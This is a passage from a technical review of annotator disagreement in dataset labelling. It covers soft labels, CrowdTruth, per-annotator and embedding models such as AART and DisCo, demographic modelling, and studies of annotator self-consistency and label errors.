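The ranking changes if the aim is to predict the annotators' votes. On LabelMe, gold-label training had a cross-entropy of 5.2 against those votes, while soft-label training had 1.6 (lower is better). Soft-label training also scored better on the other four datasets that had gold labels for training. Some of this advantage comes from scoring the soft-label models on the same kind of target they learned from.

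Leaving contested items out of training lowered accuracy on every dataset except LabelMe. On Phrase Detectives, accuracy fell from 91% to 69%.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a more recent test on detecting sexism in Arabic comments, suggests that soft labels don't teach a model much about which items divide people. Training on soft labels or individual annotators' labels changed which comments the models and annotators agreed on more than it improved their overall agreement. The soft-label models tended to rank contested comments above unanimous ones, but their probability of ranking such a pair correctly was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-frequency baseline.

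### CrowdTruth

Soft labels count every vote equally. CrowdTruth, a project by Lora Aroyo, Chris Welty and others, instead uses disagreement to score annotators, items and labels together, without assuming that each item has one correct label. Uma and colleagues describe its use on medical sentences, where annotators could choose any number of 14 relations between two highlighted terms. One sentence links a contrast agent to a disease in patients with kidney failure, and neither experts nor novices could consistently tell whether sentences like it describe a cause or a side effect.

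CrowdTruth counts the votes for each label on an item and treats the counts as a vector. The item's score for a label is the number of votes for that label divided by the vector's length. If ten annotators choose "cause" and five choose "side effect", the length is √(10² + 5²), or 11.2, and the scores are 0.89 for "cause" and 0.45 for "side effect". If the votes for another item are 8 and 7, the scores are 0.75 and 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, the first item gets only the label "cause" and the second gets both labels.

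CrowdTruth scores annotators by how well they agree with others, and labels by how consistently people use them. In its later version, the scores depend on one another, so the program recalculates them repeatedly. Disagreeing with others about a sentence that divides everyone should then count less against an annotator than disagreeing about a clear one.

Annotators judged the quoted insults "not toxic" by 7 to 3, and Dawid and Skene's model gave that label a probability close to 1. CrowdTruth's basic scores, 0.92 for "not toxic" and 0.39 for "toxic", preserve the minority view. CrowdTruth's later version could still reduce the three annotators' influence, because they disagree with most of the group on every quoted insult.

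On the medical sentences, CrowdTruth's labels for the "cause" relation matched the expert labels 80.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for majority voting and 76.0% for Dawid and Skene's model. The researchers tried several thresholds before choosing one, which may have raised CrowdTruth's score. Classifiers trained on CrowdTruth's labels and on majority votes were both 75.2% accurate, but F1 was 76% with CrowdTruth's labels and 65% with majority votes.

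### How many annotators does a soft label need?

If a share p of all suitable annotators would call a comment toxic, a soft label from n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows this error for p = 0.6.

| Annotators | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

Halving the sampling error in a soft label takes four times as many annotators. Small panels can also miss a split entirely. If a population divides 60 to 40, three people drawn from it will all agree 28% of the time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) trains a model on soft labels from HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts with three labels each. Uma and colleagues cite earlier work on what pronouns refer to, in which ambiguity only began to show up with at least five annotators per item.

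Large panels are affordable for a test set but rarely for a whole training set. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten labels, so 100 labels cost up to $5 per item. At that rate, relabelling the 570,000 pairs in SNLI would cost up to $2.85 million. Image labels cost less because naming an animal is quicker than judging an inference. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 per 200 labels, or about 38 cents for the 51 labels on each image.

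#### More labels or more items?

For training, labelling more items is often better than collecting more labels per item, because a network can combine labels from similar items. Suppose a project can afford 1,000 labels for comments that quote an insult. On average, 60% of people would call such a comment toxic, but the share varies between comments with a standard deviation of 0.1. One label on each of 1,000 comments estimates the average with a standard error of 0.015. The standard error rises to 0.017 with five labels on each of 200 comments, and to 0.035 with 100 labels on each of ten comments.

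This calculation assumes that new comments are free and that annotators are equally careful. It is hard to tell who is careless when each comment has only one label, so collecting a few labels per comment is a sensible compromise. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's results suggest feeding these labels to the network individually.

Testing needs more labels per item. If a model predicts 0.6 for a particular comment, even five votes are too few to tell whether it is right. A smaller test set with 50 or 100 labels per item is much more informative.

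Projects can also save money by concentrating on contested items, for example by collecting five labels for every item and buying more only where annotators disagree. Peterson and colleagues found most of the uncertainty in about 30% of their images. But this method would miss many minority views. If 20% of people dissent on an item, the first five annotators will all choose the majority label 33% of the time.

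### What if some of the votes are careless?

The main objection to soft labels is that they mix ambiguity with carelessness. Suppose every attentive reader would call a comment toxic, but a fifth of annotators click at random. The soft label will be about 0.9, just as it would be if one reader in ten sincerely thought the comment harmless. Adding annotators would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether carelessness or real disagreement produced it.

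Random clicking does the most damage to clear-cut items. If attentive readers split 60 to 40, the same random clicking changes the soft label only from 0.60 to 0.58.

Errors can cause a substantial part of disagreement. Uma and colleagues cite an analysis of disagreements over what phrases refer to in OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text. It attributes 25% of them to annotators' errors, 31% to real ambiguity, and 43% to problems with the interface or the labelling scheme. A soft label would reproduce disagreement from all three sources.

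Researchers can screen annotators before trusting their disagreement. Nie and colleagues first gave workers five easy questions, and 40% failed. They then mixed clear-cut items into the real work and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them. Even so, the remaining workers were right on only about 92% of the clear-cut items. Carelessness may explain the seven people who thought the woman with headphones was listening to music, but the 50 to 50 split over the parachute is far too large to be explained that way.

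Random mistakes also can't explain why similar splits recur among different annotators. Nie and colleagues asked a separate group of 100 people to label a sample of the same pairs. The two groups chose the same majority label for 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs, and their vote shares were much closer to each other than to any model's predictions. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that inattention should spread ratings out rather than gather them into two clusters.

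But annotators can also disagree because some of them repeatedly make the same mistake. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns phrases such as "began the book", which leave out an action like reading. Annotators disagreed about what followed from such sentences because they found it hard to imagine other scenarios. The paper argues that models shouldn't be trained to reproduce this disagreement, because usually only one of the labels is correct.

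Another option is to clean the votes first by using an annotator model's probabilities as the soft label. On Phrase Detectives, Uma and colleagues raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.8% by using MACE's probabilities instead of plain vote shares. The average entropy of the labels, a measure of how evenly they are spread, fell from 0.38 to 0.09, so MACE removed most of the disagreement. That may be reasonable for this dataset, where ambiguity explains only about 13% of the disagreements. In part-of-speech tagging, where many disputed cases are debatable even among linguists, the same method lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 78.3%.

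Fornaciari and colleagues' design limits the damage differently, because careless votes never become the target for the main output. But anyone who wants to know how people would split between the labels has to use the second output, which still learns from those votes.

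## How does a neural network represent each annotator's way of labelling?

Soft labels leave out who cast each vote, so a network trained on them can't learn whether the same people object to every quoted insult. A *perspectivist model* keeps this information and predicts how particular annotators or groups will label an item, without assuming that the item has one correct label.

### One output per annotator

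In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) gave each annotator a separate output. Their network starts with an *encoder*, the language model BERT, which turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. Each annotator then has a *head*, a small classifier that weights those numbers in its own way and outputs a probability for each label. Rodrigues and Pereira's crowd layer also has a part for each annotator, but users remove those parts after training, whereas they keep the heads for their predictions.

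The loss adds up the errors on all the labels that exist:

L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log pⱼ(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the text of item i, yᵢⱼ is the label annotator j gave it, and pⱼ is the probability that j's head assigns to that label. The inner sum covers only the annotators who labelled the item, so a label from Ann adjusts her head and the shared encoder but not Ben's head. The model's predictions of Ben's labels still improve, because his head uses a better encoding of the text.

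The researchers tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Its 18 annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each, and most posts have three labels. The table gives F1 for hate speech and the training time for one of five rounds.

| Model | F1, majority vote | F1, individual labels | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority votes | 57.3 | none | 20.5 |
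| A separate network per annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Shared encoder, one joint layer for all annotators | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Shared encoder, one head per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

Separate heads did best, even at predicting the majority vote. But the last two designs, as the paper describes them, can express exactly the same predictions for a yes-or-no label. If training details alone can produce a 2.6-point gap between those two, the 2.2-point lead of separate heads over majority-vote training is not strong evidence that they are the better design.

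Results were weaker on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by 82 people, where separate heads beat majority-vote training on only two of six emotions. Some heads had almost nothing to learn from, since annotators marked fear in just 1.6% of comments and six annotators had fewer than 100 labels. After the researchers removed the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, separate heads did better on four of the six emotions, although the ranges of scores still overlapped.

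#### Disagreement between heads

The heads also provide a measure of uncertainty. If n₁ heads predict "hateful", n₀ predict "not hateful" and n is the total, the variance of the predictions is

u = n₁n₀ / n²

With 18 heads, u is 0.25 when they split evenly, 0.14 when they split 15 to 3, and 0 when they all agree. On the Gab posts, u averaged 0.049 when the heads' majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. It also tracked annotators' actual disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with a high u to human moderators.

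However, predicting the amount of disagreement doesn't require separate heads. The researchers also trained a network with one output to predict it directly, and this network did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. Separate heads are more useful for predicting which annotators will disagree.

#### Thousands of annotators

A head for a yes-or-no label has only about 1,500 parameters, so even 8,000 heads would add about 12 million to an encoder with roughly 110 million. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues worried that their design would need too much computation for datasets with thousands of annotators, but Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) later trained a network with 5,002 heads in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*.

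The shortage of labels is harder to overcome. Their annotators had labelled 22 comments each on average, very few for fitting 1,500 numbers. Even many labels may not be enough if the task is complicated. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), crowdworkers choose a connecting word for two sentences. With the finest set of labels, each item received 6.3 different labels on average, and the paper warns that individual stances can be hard to learn even from annotators with many labels.

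### Annotators as vectors

An *annotator embedding* is a learned vector that represents one annotator's way of labelling. Annotators share one classifier instead of each having their own, and it receives both the annotator's vector and the text's vector. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) presents one such model, AART (Annotator-Aware Representations for Texts). AART adds the annotator's vector to the text's vector, which has the same length, and classifies the sum.

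Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the classifier adds them to get the log odds of "toxic". Ann's vector is (1, 1) and Ben's is (−1, −1).

| Comment | Comment's vector | Plus Ann's vector | Plus Ben's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swears about the weather | (1, −1) | (2, 0), 88% toxic | (0, −2), 12% toxic |
| Calls another user worthless | (3, 1) | (4, 2), 99.8% toxic | (2, 0), 88% toxic |

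The model predicts opposite labels for the first comment and the same label for the second.

Ann's log odds are 4 higher than Ben's for both comments, and would be for any other comment. If the shared classifier is a single linear layer, as the paper's description suggests, an annotator's vector shifts the log odds by the same amount for every comment. For yes-or-no labels, the vector then has the same effect as a single number, much like the annotator's severity in Kennedy and colleagues' model.

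A fixed shift for each annotator is too simple to represent some disagreements. In an earlier example, Ann labelled quoted insults toxic and sarcastic comments non-toxic, while Ben did the reverse. Fixed shifts cannot reproduce that pattern, because the annotator with the higher shift is more likely to choose "toxic" on every comment.

Multiplying the comment's vector by the annotator's would let the model represent annotators who label the same comments in opposite ways. Suppose a quoted insult has the vector (2, 0), a sarcastic comment has (0, 2), Ann has (1, −1) and Ben has (−1, 1). If we multiply matching numbers and add the results, Ann's log odds are 2 for the insult and −2 for the sarcastic comment, and Ben's are −2 and 2. Separate heads can also represent this pattern, since each one weights the text differently.

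#### Learning from a few labels

AART's loss has three parts:

L = prediction error + λ × length of the annotator vectors + α × contrastive loss

The constants λ and α weight the last two parts of the loss. The second part penalizes long vectors. For an annotator who has given only two labels, a long vector can't reduce the prediction error by much, so the vector stays near zero and the predictions stay close to the shared ones, as in partial pooling. The contrastive loss compares annotators who labelled the same text, pulling their vectors together if they chose the same label and apart if they didn't.

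Mokhberian and colleagues compared AART with a model that has a separate output head for each annotator and with a model trained on majority votes. They averaged F1 over annotators, so an annotator with five labels counts as much as one with 500.

| Dataset | Annotators | Average labels each | Majority-vote model | Separate heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
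| Irony in social media | 74 | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 334 | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

Separate heads did worse on all three datasets than a model that predicts the same label for everybody. When every label counted equally, however, they beat the majority-vote model on all three and slightly beat AART on irony (66.8 against 66.2). Separate heads therefore work well for annotators who label many items and badly for those who label few.

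The researchers also measured how much less accurate each model was for the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels than for the rest. On the offensive tweets, this gap was 0.14 for separate heads and 0.06 for AART. On the toxic tweets it was 0.07 and 0.03, and on irony there was little difference. The majority-vote model had the smallest gap on the offensive tweets, 0.03, although Mokhberian and colleagues describe AART as the most equitable of the three models. The majority-vote model learns nothing about individuals, so it can't use prolific annotators' extra labels to tailor its predictions to them.

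The benefit of modelling individuals is clearer for the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority. For them, the majority-vote model's gap was between 0.14 and 0.20, and both AART and separate heads reduced it to between 0.04 and 0.12.

### Predicting the label and the distribution together

We can estimate how a whole population would label a comment by predicting everyone's label and counting the predictions. *Disagreement Matters* (Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model for this purpose called DisCo ("Distribution from Context"). It turns an item and an annotator's identifier into separate vectors and passes both through shared non-linear layers, which allow an annotator's vector to have different effects on different comments.

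During training, DisCo makes three predictions for each pair:

- the label that this annotator gave this item
- the distribution of labels that the item received from everyone
- the distribution of labels that the annotator gave to all items

The second and third predictions help when labels are scarce. If Ben has labelled only ten comments, the second helps the network learn how much a comment divides people, and the third helps it learn how often he chooses "toxic" in general.

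For a new comment, DisCo makes a prediction for every annotator in the training data and averages them. In the example above, Ann's 88% and Ben's 12% for the comment about the weather average to 50%, while the average for the insult is 94%. An average of 50% could also come from two annotators who are each unsure, but the individual predictions would distinguish that from disagreement.

Weerasooriya and colleagues compared DisCo's predicted label distributions with the actual ones on seven datasets, using Kullback-Leibler divergence (lower is better). The strongest competing model pools labels from items with similar label distributions and does not use annotator identity. DisCo did better on three datasets, including LabelMe (0.21 against the other model's 1.64) and a set of posts labelled for whether the writer meant to offend (0.55 against 0.99). The other model did better on the remaining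 four, including GoEmotions (0.71 against DisCo's 1.09) and a set of movie reviews (0.59 against 1.39). Using annotator identity therefore does not always give the best prediction of the overall label distribution.

DisCo beat a crowd layer on all seven datasets, though the crowd layer is meant to recover one true label. Removing DisCo's two extra predictions made it worse on five datasets and better on two. Removing them had the largest effect on GoEmotions, where the divergence was 4.12 without them.

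DisCo weights every training annotator equally when it averages, so the result reflects the particular people who did the labelling. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that users could instead average over one demographic group if they knew which annotators belonged to it.

### Do demographic groups explain the labels?

In their 2022 work on *jury learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues took up the idea of choosing whose labels to predict. Their network predicts an annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's own vector and vectors for the annotator's demographic groups. The user decides what kinds of people sit on the jury, and the system combines the predicted ratings of annotators who fit. A user detecting online harassment might reserve seats for women and Black people, who are often its targets.

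Suppose the model predicts that 70% of one group and 30% of another would call a comment toxic. A jury with six people from each group has six expected votes for "toxic", which is a tie. With nine from the first group and three from the second, it has 7.2, so the jury will probably find the comment toxic. The user has to choose and defend the jury's composition, whereas in an ordinary majority vote the composition depends on who signed up to label the data.

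#### Evidence for demographic information

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, argue that adding demographic groups as an extra input is not enough. Their model, DEM-MoE, is a *mixture of experts*, a network that uses only some of its sub-networks, called experts, for each prediction. It joins the text's vector to vectors for the annotator and their demographic attributes. A small gating layer scores the experts, selects the two or three with the highest scores, and combines their outputs into a predicted rating. Annotators from similar groups can share experts, and the training loss encourages experts to specialise.

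The researchers compared DEM-MoE with five other models on five datasets. The largest contains 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, which about 17,000 Americans rated for toxicity. On this dataset, DEM-MoE had the lowest error in every demographic group, while the researchers' version of jury learning did much worse than on the other datasets. DEM-MoE also had the lowest error for most attributes on ratings of offensiveness and of doctors' communication with patients. On conversations rated for safety, where demographics predicted the ratings poorly, a fine-tuned language model did better than DEM-MoE, which relied almost entirely on two of its experts.

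The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demographic information, because the models differ in their architecture as well as their inputs. The gating layer also receives the text and the annotator's own vector, so experts can specialise in things other than demographics. When Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each toxic comment, DEM-MoE performed only about as well as the leading alternatives.

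DisCo's developers have since added information about annotators too, in a shared-task entry described in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025). *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) went further with a model that learns how much weight to give each demographic attribute. The model gave race and age the most weight in two datasets, one about the safety of conversations and one about political offence. These weights rank the demographic attributes against one another, but don't compare them with the information in an annotator's own labels.

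#### Evidence against it

Orlikowski and colleagues tested that comparison using 111,780 labels from the same toxicity ratings. They started with one head per annotator, then added a layer for each demographic group between the encoder and the heads, so that all women, for example, shared one layer and all men another. In a third version, they shuffled the annotators among the groups, which kept the extra parameters but removed the real demographic information.

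For women, F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The researchers also tried age, education and sexual orientation, and found no statistically significant benefit for any group. The shuffled version often had the highest average score.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025), which Orlikowski also co-wrote, fine-tuned large language models to predict individuals' ratings. Adding gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, but training on the individuals' own annotations improved them by a relatively large margin.

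#### The ecological fallacy

Groups of annotators can differ on average even when knowing a person's group does little to predict how that person labels. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example of white annotators, who are more likely on average to label African-American English toxic, though this doesn't mean that every white annotator is more likely to do so.

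Suppose women call 55% of a set of comments toxic on average and men call 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points within each group. With enough annotators, the difference between the groups would be highly significant. But if we pick one woman and one man at random, the woman will call more comments toxic than the man only about 59% of the time.

Knowing a new annotator's gender shifts our estimate by five points. Once they have labelled 20 comments, partial pooling gives their own labels about 64% of the weight, and gender shifts the estimate by 1.8 points. After 100 labels, the shift is half a point.

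This helps to explain why the studies disagree. Orlikowski and colleagues' network was trained on labels from every annotator it was tested on, so demographics could add little. In Xu and colleagues' toxicity data, only 40% of annotators overlapped between training and testing. For annotators absent from training, demographics were the only personal information available. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, the jury learning study found an improvement from group information, but its comparison was with a model that predicts one aggregated label rather than one that uses information about individual annotators.

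Orlikowski and colleagues also expect demographics to help more when the comments are about the groups in question, but their data covered toxicity in general. They tested only one attribute at a time, so they would have missed any effect specific to, say, older women.

### Grouping annotators by agreement

A model can also share information between annotators without any demographic data, by grouping people who label alike. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested this as a way to reduce the number of heads. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond Majority Voting* on sentiment, emotion and hate speech data, mostly in African languages.

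One study calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both had labelled, then used a standard clustering algorithm to group annotators with high agreement. A majority vote within each cluster gave every item one label per cluster. The network then had one head for each cluster instead of one for each annotator. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, this replaced 11 heads with three. One of the 11 annotators had labelled 7,982 texts and another 676, so clustering also evened out the amount of training data for each head.

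The study covers 40 datasets, 25 of which had so few annotators that clustering wasn't needed. In the other 15, cluster heads outperformed individual heads 11 times, and average F1 rose from 57 to 64.

Most of this improvement comes from three sentiment datasets, and at least one of those comparisons looks unfair. On Nigerian Pidgin, F1 rose from 25.1 with individual heads to 62.5 with cluster heads. A model that labelled every text "negative" would have scored about 24, so the individual heads probably failed to train properly. On the other 12 datasets, the average gain was about 1.5 points.

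Belay and colleagues scored every model against the overall majority vote, so their results show that clustering can help predict the majority, but not that it preserves minority views. Clustering could easily lose some of those views, since the majority in each cluster outvotes the rest. They also based the number of clusters on the smallest number of labels on any item, usually three, rather than on how many points of view the annotators had.

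### New annotators, privacy and careless habits

A model can't learn a vector for someone whose labels it has never seen. DEM-MoE gives all such people the same default vector, chosen at random before training. It would be better to ask newcomers to label a few items and fit a vector to their answers while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A model that treats each annotator as a fixed shift could learn something useful from 20 labels, but learning someone's separate rules for sarcasm, quotation and swearing would take more labels. New annotators are less of a problem for DisCo's purpose, as long as the annotators in the training data are typical of the population.

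#### Privacy and stereotypes

A good model of an annotator is also a record of that person's opinions. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that such a record is especially sensitive for hate speech, where annotators may not want to be connected with their labels. Removing names isn't enough to hide their identities if the data includes demographics. Xu and colleagues' data on doctors' communication came from 589 annotators with 478 different combinations of age, race, education, trust in doctors and other attributes, so at least 367 of them had a combination that no other annotator shared. Someone who knew these facts about one of those 367 could probably find that person's ratings.

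Agreement-based clusters and plain annotator vectors don't require annotators' demographic details. They also reduce the risk of stereotyping, which Xu and Jurgens consider greatest when a model uses coarse demographic categories or has little data about a group. Its predictions for a minority may then reflect a stereotype of that group's views, even if the model was built to represent them.

Xu and colleagues asked several language models to rate items from the point of view of a person with a given demographic profile. Llama 3.3 70B did best overall, but on politeness and doctors' communication it was further from people's real ratings than a constant guess of the average rating. Its errors averaged 0.93 and 1.02 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the constant guess. It beat the constant guess on the other three datasets.

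#### Habits that aren't opinions

Heads and embeddings learn any regular pattern in someone's labels, whatever its cause. If a crowdworker clicks "toxic" on every comment to finish sooner, the model will learn to predict "toxic" for that person, perhaps very accurately. MACE would treat this worker as a spammer, whereas DisCo would count the worker's predicted labels as one more opinion. Weerasooriya and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators are almost certainly unreliable and that their approach doesn't account for this. Mokhberian and colleagues say that theirs can't separate noise from natural disagreement.

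Mokhberian and colleagues also added 16 invented annotators to their data, eight who always chose the majority label and eight who always chose a different one. Training clearly separated the two groups' vectors. But someone who always contradicts the majority doesn't hold a recognisable view about offensive language, and might have confused the labels. The distance between two annotators' vectors therefore doesn't show that they have different perspectives.

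Removing annotators whom the model predicts poorly is risky too. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest keeping only the best-performing annotator heads as one way to handle sparse labels, but warn that choosing heads to match the majority vote could exclude minority views even more than majority voting does.

Xu and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators give an item the same label when they see it again. Someone who clicks at random would often fail this test, but a worker who calls everything toxic would always pass it.

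## Can the sources of disagreement be told apart from the labels?

A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would fix its value uniquely. Suppose ten annotators label a comment and split 6 to 4 in favour of "toxic". At least three accounts fit the votes:

- *Error*: the comment is toxic, and each annotator has a 60% chance of recognising this.
- *Coin toss*: the comment is ambiguous, and each annotator in effect tosses a coin that lands on "toxic" 60% of the time.
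- *Two camps*: 60% of people are certain that the comment is toxic, and 40% are certain that it isn't.

Both accounts give a 25% probability of exactly six "toxic" votes out of ten, and both predict about 600 "toxic" votes from a thousand annotators. Votes on that comment therefore can't reveal the cause of the split, however many people vote. Dawid and Skene's model can estimate annotators' accuracy from many items, but only because it assumes the error account. A similar problem affects reward models that estimate a mean and a variance for each response.

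### What other data can settle

Asking the same annotators again would help. If they don't remember their first answers, the error and coin-toss accounts both predict that 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% will repeat their label, whereas everyone will if there are two camps. Their labels on clear-cut comments also help, because people who are only 60% accurate in general will get many of those wrong.

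| Extra data | Error | Coin toss | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people label the comment | 60% say "toxic" | 60% say "toxic" | 60% say "toxic" |
| The same people label it again | 52% repeat their label | 52% repeat their label | 100% repeat their label |
| The same people label clear-cut comments | about 60% correct | nearly all correct | nearly all correct |
| Dissenters reread their own reasons | most withdraw them | they may defend either label | they stand by them |

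Repeat labels and clear-cut comments can separate these three accounts only because the accounts are so simple. If annotators are 60% accurate on this comment because it is unusually hard, they will still do well on clear-cut ones. The error account then predicts the same results as the coin toss in the first three rows, and only the annotators' reasons could distinguish the two.

Even if annotators label every item the same way twice, their disagreement with each other may not be a difference of opinion. Someone who doesn't know a slur will miss it both times. Someone who has settled on one reading of a vague guideline will keep applying it, which new instructions would reveal but repeat labels wouldn't. For this reason, Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies to check whether clarifying the task removes the disagreement.

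An ambiguous item can also produce stable labels. In the earlier dialogue about sending "it" to Corning, an annotator who takes "it" to be the boxcar may never notice that it could be the engine. In *LiveNLI*, annotators labelled sentence pairs and explained their choices. They could choose several labels for a pair, but chose only one in 83% of responses, according to *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023). Most of the variation therefore came from differences between people, not from each person's uncertainty, though one round can't show whether they would have chosen the same label again.

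### How often do people contradict themselves?

Researchers rarely ask annotators to label the same item more than once. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Many of these had repeated the items in the same session, when annotators might remember their earlier answers.

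Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They recruited crowdworkers to label these items twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people completed both rounds.

| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement with own earlier label | Disagreement due to stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
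| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. People with fixed views would always agree with themselves, while people who all chose an item's label at random with the same probabilities would agree with themselves only as often as with each other. Overall, people disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8%, so stable differences between people account for (33.3 − 25.8) / 33.3, or 23%, of the disagreement.

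Most of the disagreement on these items therefore came from people contradicting their own earlier labels. This is surprising for offensive language, where we might expect people to have firm views. Labels were no more stable on offensive language and sentiment than on the two linguistic tasks, although Abercrombie and colleagues had expected them to be. A few careless workers can't explain the result, since even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their labels.

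The 23% could be too high or too low. Memory of the first round would raise self-agreement, while real changes of mind would lower it. Two studies cited in the paper also found that people became less consistent as the interval grew. The figure applies to contested items, which may differ from the rest of each dataset.

Two rounds of labelling also can't show how consistency varies between people. Suppose 60% of labels for a comment are "toxic" and self-agreement is about 74%. This could happen if 47% of people always gave the same label, which was "toxic" for 60% of them, and the rest chose at random with a 60% chance of "toxic" each time. It could also happen if everyone had a favourite label and gave it 85% of the time, with "toxic" the favourite of 64% of people. Even three labels from each person wouldn't distinguish these cases. With four, 18% of people would split two and two in the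 first case, compared with 10% in the second.

#### Can consistency separate subjectivity from ambiguity?

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective if annotators disagree with each other but each gives the same label when shown the item again. If annotators also change their own labels, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. To test this, two researchers classified each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and settled their differences by discussion. Their classifications were not significantly related to agreement between annotators or to annotators' agreement with themselves.

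This wasn't a strong test, because the two researchers had low agreement on the classifications themselves, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks. Another weakness of the proposal is that it would count an ambiguous item as subjective if each annotator had settled on one reading.

Inconsistency doesn't always come from lack of skill. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert who had designed the labels divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for segment starts but only 0.17 to 0.29 for labels. In two of the myths, the sequence of functions stayed much the same but tended to shift by one step. One reader is weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that changes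 in a person's labels can have some structure.

### Checking annotators' reasons

Repeat labels show that an annotator has changed their answer, but not whether the earlier answer was a mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to give reasons for their labels and later to judge those reasons.

Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. They could give a sentence pair more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's reasons without names and judged whether each made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgements in total. The researchers counted a label on a sentence pair as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason.

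In one item, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The annotators had to decide whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, but both later rejected their own reasons, so their labels counted as errors.

#### How many labels were errors?

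The first round produced 878 labels, counting each label once per item even if several people gave it. Annotators later judged their own reasons, which left 749 labels, so 129 (14.7%) were errors. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Errors were common, but removing them left most of the variation beyond one label per item. The error rate may be lower in ordinary data, because these items came from ChaosNLI, which contains items that had already divided annotators.

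Asking annotators to reconsider their own labels is an imperfect test of error. An annotator who misunderstands a sentence the same way twice will stand by the mistake, and another may withdraw a defensible label after reading a persuasive reason for a different one. In the newspaper example, two of the other three annotators accepted the reason for "contradiction" even though the annotator who wrote it no longer did.

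Requiring approval from at least two of the other three annotators, instead of from the writer, would have left 642 labels. The two tests differed most on "neutral", where writers stood by 92 reasons that their peers rejected. Whether these are errors depends on whether the writers' or the peers' judgement is used.

Annotators' reasons can also show differences that don't appear in their labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) found that, in about 13% of LiveNLI, people gave the same label after understanding the text differently.

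#### Finding errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether programs could find the 129 errors without using the writers' reassessments. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table gives average precision, which is higher when errors are nearer the top and reaches 100% for a perfect ranking.

| Method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
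| Random order | 14.7% | about 15 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the reasons | 17.6% | 21 |
| Datamaps | 22.8% | about 24 |
| GPT-4, reading the reasons | 31.3% | 46 |
| Fewest votes from ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Least approval from the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 |

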